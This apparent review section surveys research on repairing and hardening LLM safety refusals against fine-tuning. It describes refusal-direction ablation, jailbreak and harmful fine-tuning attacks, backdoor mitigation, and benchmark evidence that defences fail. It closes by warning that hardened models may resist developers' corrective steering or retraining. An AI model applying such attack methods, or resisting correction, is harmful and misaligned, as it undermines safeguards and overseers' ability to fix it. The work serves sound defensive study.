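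Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair the weights directly. Their method, SPECTRA, uses the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The researchers choose the layer and token position where removing this direction best suppresses refusal and adding it can cause refusal. They take the direction r from the original model, scale it to length 1 and change a matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

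W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π keeps only the output directions that harmful prompts use most, and α sets the strength. If the old output was h, the new output is

h + α (r · Πh) r

With α = 0.1, a harmful prompt with r · Πh = 8 gains 0.8 along the refusal direction, while a harmless prompt with r · Πh = 0.5 gains 0.05. SPECTRA multiplies the refusal signal already in that matrix's output, so it would add nothing if fine-tuning had completely erased that signal.

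Fine-tuning often shifted the best layer or token for the refusal direction. The next table lists the best layer and token for publicly available fine-tunes of Llama 2 Chat 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the repair. The attacks are strings found by automated search and harmful requests from the model's specialist field.

| Model | Layer: original, fine-tuned | Token: original, fine-tuned | Searched strings | Specialist requests |
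|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medicine | 14, 13 | last, fifth from last | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama, law | 14, 12 | last, second from last | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama, finance | 14, 12 | last, fifth from last | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma, medicine | 31, 21 | last, last | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma, finance | 31, 31 | last, fifth from last | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The repair worked best with the original model's direction at the fine-tuned model's layer. In a test on the medical Llama without Π, this combination cut the success rate of searched strings from 31 to 4 per cent. The rate fell only to 20 per cent with the same direction at the original model's layer, and to 25 per cent with the fine-tuned model's direction at its own layer. A shift of one or two layers could still be noise, because several neighbouring layers may score almost equally well and the selection used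 only 160 prompts of each kind.

Chhabra and colleagues also traced the lost refusal signal in the medical Llama. At layer 13, the output along the refusal direction on harmful prompts had fallen by about a quarter. Restoring the layer's original weights, on the same inputs, recovered almost none of it. The loss therefore came from changes in earlier layers, not from changes to layer 13's own weights.

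The repair raised false refusals by at most 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca requests. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a stricter test. The finance version of Gemma also lost 5 points on one reading test after the repair, and attack strings found by search still worked on two of the Llama models more than 40 per cent of the time.

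### Late failure or distributed change

On the late-routing account, the lower layers still deliver the information needed for refusal, and fine-tuning damages the few late MLPs that act on it. The alternative is that fine-tuning makes small changes in many layers, and late layers fail because their input has changed. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Late routing failure | Distributed change | Evidence so far |
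|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the original stream at every position | Refusal returns only near the top | Refusal can return lower down | It returned from mid-network upwards in most of six models after harmful training |
| Keep the upper layers frozen during fine-tuning | Refusal survives | Refusal can still fail | Most refusals disappeared after harmful training |
| Split a layer's lost refusal signal into weights and inputs | Late layers lose it through their own weights | They lose it through their inputs | Almost all through inputs, but only at one middle layer of one model |

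If training on a few examples restores a model's safety behavior, that doesn't show whether further fine-tuning disrupted a route in the later layers or made many small changes in earlier ones. The examples could repair the route, or they could add a new offset that compensates for the small changes.

Other measurements suggest that the damage isn't confined to the last layers. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary instruction training, and that limiting the drift reduced the loss of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the greatest disturbance in the middle-to-late layers, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal in MLPs and in the middle of the network. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning of a speech-processing model cut the residual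 stream's projection on the refusal direction at layer 26 from about 310 to 37. In this case the late signal itself shrank, rather than staying intact and being outweighed by another signal. Yet attacks succeeded only about 9 per cent of the time, so a weak signal can still be enough for refusal.

The evidence currently favours the explanation that the failure starts with changes spread across many layers and becomes visible in the late layers. This also fits the offset that Lee, Bai and colleagues found, since safety training built that offset through small changes in many layers, and fine-tuning could cancel it in the same way. But the strongest tests used harmful training data. In full fine-tuning on harmless data, the fault could still lie in the late MLPs, and the tests in the table would settle whether it does.

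### Testing a model before others fine-tune it

A developer can't test every dataset that customers might use, but can measure how much ordinary training the refusals withstand.

1. *Measure refusal before and after harmless fine-tuning.* Fine-tune several copies on at least two ordinary datasets, with 100 and several thousand examples, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a test of general ability. Score explicit refusals and unsafe answers separately, because a model can avoid giving harmful help without refusing. In the study by Lee, Lee and colleagues, the two scores disagreed on about a tenth of answers to harmful prompts.
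2. *Plot the refusal margin at each layer.* Show the refusal and compliance logits separately, with harmless prompts as a control. Suppose the final margin falls from +6 to -2. If the refusal logit went from 14 to 13 and the compliance logit from 8 to 15, compliance has overridden refusal. If they went from 14 to 7 and from 8 to 9, the refusal signal itself has faded.
3. *Find where the damage begins.* Patch the original stream into the fine-tuned model at every position and report the lowest layer at which half of the lost refusals return. At the layers where the margin falls, run the original weights on the fine-tuned model's inputs to separate reactions from new writes.
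4. *Measure how easily refusal returns.* Train on 10, 50 and 250 safety examples, then test on kinds of harm that those examples don't cover and on harmless requests. Give the same examples to a base model without safety training. If it learns to refuse just as quickly, fast recovery isn't evidence that the earlier safety training survived.

The first step determines whether the safety training held, and the others help explain a failure and choose a repair. If safety training is easy to restore, a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can repair and retest each version before release. This offers much less protection for an open-weight model, because whoever fine-tunes it can skip the repair.

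## Training a model to withstand a disturbance

Since developers can't repair every fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model, some researchers try to prepare the model in advance. They disturb its residual stream during safety training and train it to give the right answer anyway. This favours weights that make the later layers absorb the disturbance, or at least keep it from changing the output.

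### An inner and an outer step

The usual method alternates between two steps. An inner step finds a small perturbation that does as much harm as possible, and an outer step changes the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. If θ stands for the weights, h for the activations, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss on safe answers, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over ||δ|| ≤ ρ of L(θ, h + δ) ]

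The perturbation's length needs a cap, ρ, because the inner step could otherwise overwrite the activations so completely that no later layer could recover the answer.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, apply this to the output of every attention layer, using harmful prompts paired with safe answers. A first pass through the model gives g_l, the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output. The perturbation is then

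δ_l = ρ g_l / ||g||

where ||g|| is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so ||g|| is 0.5. With ρ = 2, the perturbations have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and together they raise the loss by about 2 × 0.5 = 1. A second pass runs the same prompt with these vectors added, and an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss. The next update starts with new perturbations, because the changed weights have different weak points. The finished model runs without any added vectors.

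The extra pass roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama 2 7B. Random perturbations would take less time, but they worked less well. With random perturbations at one noise level, the model gave unsafe answers to 56 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning and scored 74 per cent on the task it was fine-tuned for. With gradient-based perturbations, the figures were 49 and 94 per cent.

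In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples of a harmless classification task with some harmful examples mixed in. When 5 per cent were harmful, the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent after ordinary safety training. When 20 per cent were harmful, the gap was smaller, at 56.6 per cent compared with 60.0. The Vaccine model's rate was also 6.2 points lower when none of the examples were harmful, which means that much of its advantage had little to do with resisting harmful data.

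### Choosing what the perturbation should cause

Vaccine's inner step makes the safe answer less likely but doesn't target a particular replacement. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead search for a perturbation that produces a particular harmful answer, then train the model to give the safe answer while that perturbation is present. They perturb four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's tokens, and cap the perturbation separately at each layer.

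They tested this, together with perturbations of the token embeddings, on Llama 3 8B. An attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer succeeded 49 per cent of the time on the original model, 14 per cent after refusal training and 7 per cent after refusal training with perturbations. MMLU accuracy fell from 64 to 61 per cent. The method also weakened backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully. DPO alone left harmful behaviour in all five backdoored models, while DPO with perturbations greatly reduced it in each, even when the training data didn't contain the trigger. Resistance to artificial perturbations can therefore extend to unfamiliar inputs.

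Refusal-feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, avoids the costly search. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that successful jailbreaks tend to move the residual stream against the refusal direction. On a share of the harmful training examples, they therefore remove that direction from every layer:

h' = h - (r · h) r

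where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The model has to learn to refuse using whatever other evidence of harm remains. Because training can move the refusal direction, they recalculate it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Each step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training.

When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, 53.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 10.4 per cent after ReFAT and 45.0 per cent after latent adversarial training. But this test closely matches what ReFAT trains for. When the attacks were strings found by automated search, latent adversarial training did better, with a success rate of 9.1 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent for ReFAT. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested several trained defences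 with an attack that adapts to the defended model. The best defence still had a worst-case attack success rate of 58 per cent, so passing the standard test doesn't mean that refusal no longer depends on a few directions.

### From activation changes to weight changes

Huang and colleagues reason that resistance to activation changes should carry over to fine-tuning, because a changed weight affects the layers above it only by perturbing the activations they receive. Layers that tolerate such perturbations should therefore tolerate the weight change too.

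Perturbation training shapes how layers react to a changed input, but later fine-tuning adds new writes and can also retrain the layers that were meant to resist them. ρ also does not limit how large a change fine-tuning can make.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested this with much harsher fine-tuning, in which every example was harmful. The table shows how harmful a classifier judged Llama 2 Chat 7B's answers afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. RepNoise is their own method.

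| Defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 10,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helped with 1,000 examples at the lower learning rate, but made almost no difference in the stronger attacks.

Latent adversarial training can deepen unlearning without slowing relearning. Sheshadri and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples from the forget set. Retraining closed 74.7 per cent of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning and 59.9 per cent after unlearning with perturbations. Part of that difference comes from where the models started. On cybersecurity questions, accuracy rose from 28.4 to 35.0 per cent with ordinary RMU and from 24.4 to 31.0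 per cent with the perturbed version, a gain of 6.6 points in both cases.

Circuit breakers, a related method, train a model to represent harmful text in directions perpendicular to the original ones. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) found that this protected Llama 3 8B against jailbreak prompts but not against fine-tuning. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

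A more direct test would be to fine-tune a hardened model and an ordinary one, each once with the upper layers frozen and once with all layers trainable. If hardening helps only when the upper layers are frozen, then fine-tuning undoes its benefit by retraining those layers.

### Leaving later training less to build on

RepNoise tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would use. Its loss has three parts:

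L = L_harmless + α L_noise - β L_harmful

The first preserves ordinary abilities. The second pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer, and the third makes harmful answers less probable. Even after retraining, the upper layers should then have difficulty producing harmful answers, because the layers below no longer pass on the information required.

To test whether RepNoise has to change the lower layers, Rosati and colleagues froze some of the model's layers while installing the defence. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, harmfulness after an attack with 10,000 examples was 0.13, almost as low as with the full defence. With layers 0 to 10 frozen, it was 0.73, about as high as with no defence. This fits the idea that a defence confined to the upper layers is easy to train away. The results are noisy, though, since freezing only the last layer gave 0.67, much worse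 than freezing layers 20 to 31. RepNoise also failed at higher learning rates and against harmful questions from a different dataset.

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, simulates the attack itself. Its inner step perturbs the weights instead of the activations:

min over θ of [ λ L_resist(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ) ]

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. In each update, the researchers attack a copy of the model and calculate which change to the attacked weights would make the copy safer. They then apply that change to the original weights and discard the copy. This approximation avoids calculating how each original weight affects all 64 steps. The choice of L_resist matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered.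 When they instead trained the attacked model to make uncertain predictions, the resistance lasted throughout the simulated attack.

Across 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions averaged 35.2 per cent with TAR, 64.9 per cent with RMU and 70.5 per cent with no defence. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. It protected refusals much less, reducing the success rate of jailbreaks after fine-tuning from 72.5 to 63.9 per cent. It was also less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates not included in the simulated attacks.

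Booster is a variant that needs less computation. It simulates a single harmful step and trains the model so that this step has less effect. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined it with Vaccine. After poisoned fine-tuning, the combination produced the least harmful content, while Booster alone kept the most refusals, five out of ten prompts. Ten prompts and one run of each method are too few to establish a difference in refusals.

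### How the defences fared in 2026

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each attack and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. The models included versions of Llama 3 8B trained with ReFAT, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and TAR, all released by the methods' own developers. Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

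This is strong evidence against relying on these defences when an attacker has the weights. It is a less fair test of ReFAT and latent adversarial training, which mainly aim to resist jailbreaks. A worst case over hundreds of attempts also doesn't predict what happens when a customer fine-tunes once on ordinary data. The result still helps explain why the original papers were more optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in independent tests was several hundred. *Antibody* (2026) warns that a defence may work only with certain fine-tuning settings, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefits of perturbation training shrink as the share of harmful data grows.

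### Recovery while the model is writing

Some models can recover from a disturbance without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while adding an unrelated concept vector to the residual stream at every generated token. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wandered off topic, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. It restarted and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 trials. The four smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Without the added vector, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

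Here the vector is added again at every token, and the model can read its own off-topic text through attention. In absorption within a single pass, by contrast, later layers counteract an injected vector before the model produces its next token. The off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those attempts succeeded. Under steering, it tried in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of the attempts succeeded.

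It is harder to explain why a steered model stays on topic after restarting. An on-topic opening of the same length, written without steering, raised the relevance of the steered continuation from 8.7 to 30.4 points. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. However, they took the corrections from trials in which the second attempt had scored better than the first, which biases the 54.5 upward. The model may still have some internal resistance to steering. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction cut the share of answers with a second attempt from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while switching off random features did not reduce recoveries.

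An instruction to stop and return to the subject raised the share of answers with a second attempt from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and the share with a successful recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more attempts, but the proportion of attempts that succeeded stayed the same. The training examples didn't include steering, so the model may have learned to write corrections without learning to counteract the steering vector.

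### Resistance to useful corrections

These training objectives can protect harmful behaviour as well as good behaviour. If a developer swapped the safe and harmful answers, the same procedure would make harmful behaviour harder to remove. Such training could also make accidental faults harder to correct if they are part of the protected behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues raise a similar concern about steering. A model that recovers from a harmful vector may also recover from one that a developer adds to make it safer or more honest.

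A model trained to resist harmful fine-tuning can still learn harmless tasks. After RepNoise, Llama 2 Chat 7B learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the undefended model did, but those tasks didn't require changing the behaviour that RepNoise protects. Correcting a model that refuses legitimate medical questions is harder, because it means weakening some of the refusals that the developer has tried to make permanent.

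A developer can keep an unhardened copy of the model, correct that copy and then harden it, but people who receive only the hardened weights can't. Before release, the developer should therefore measure how many examples it takes to correct a wrongful refusal in each version, and how many to remove a justified one. If hardening raises both numbers equally, it has made the model harder to change in general, whether the change is a repair or an attack.
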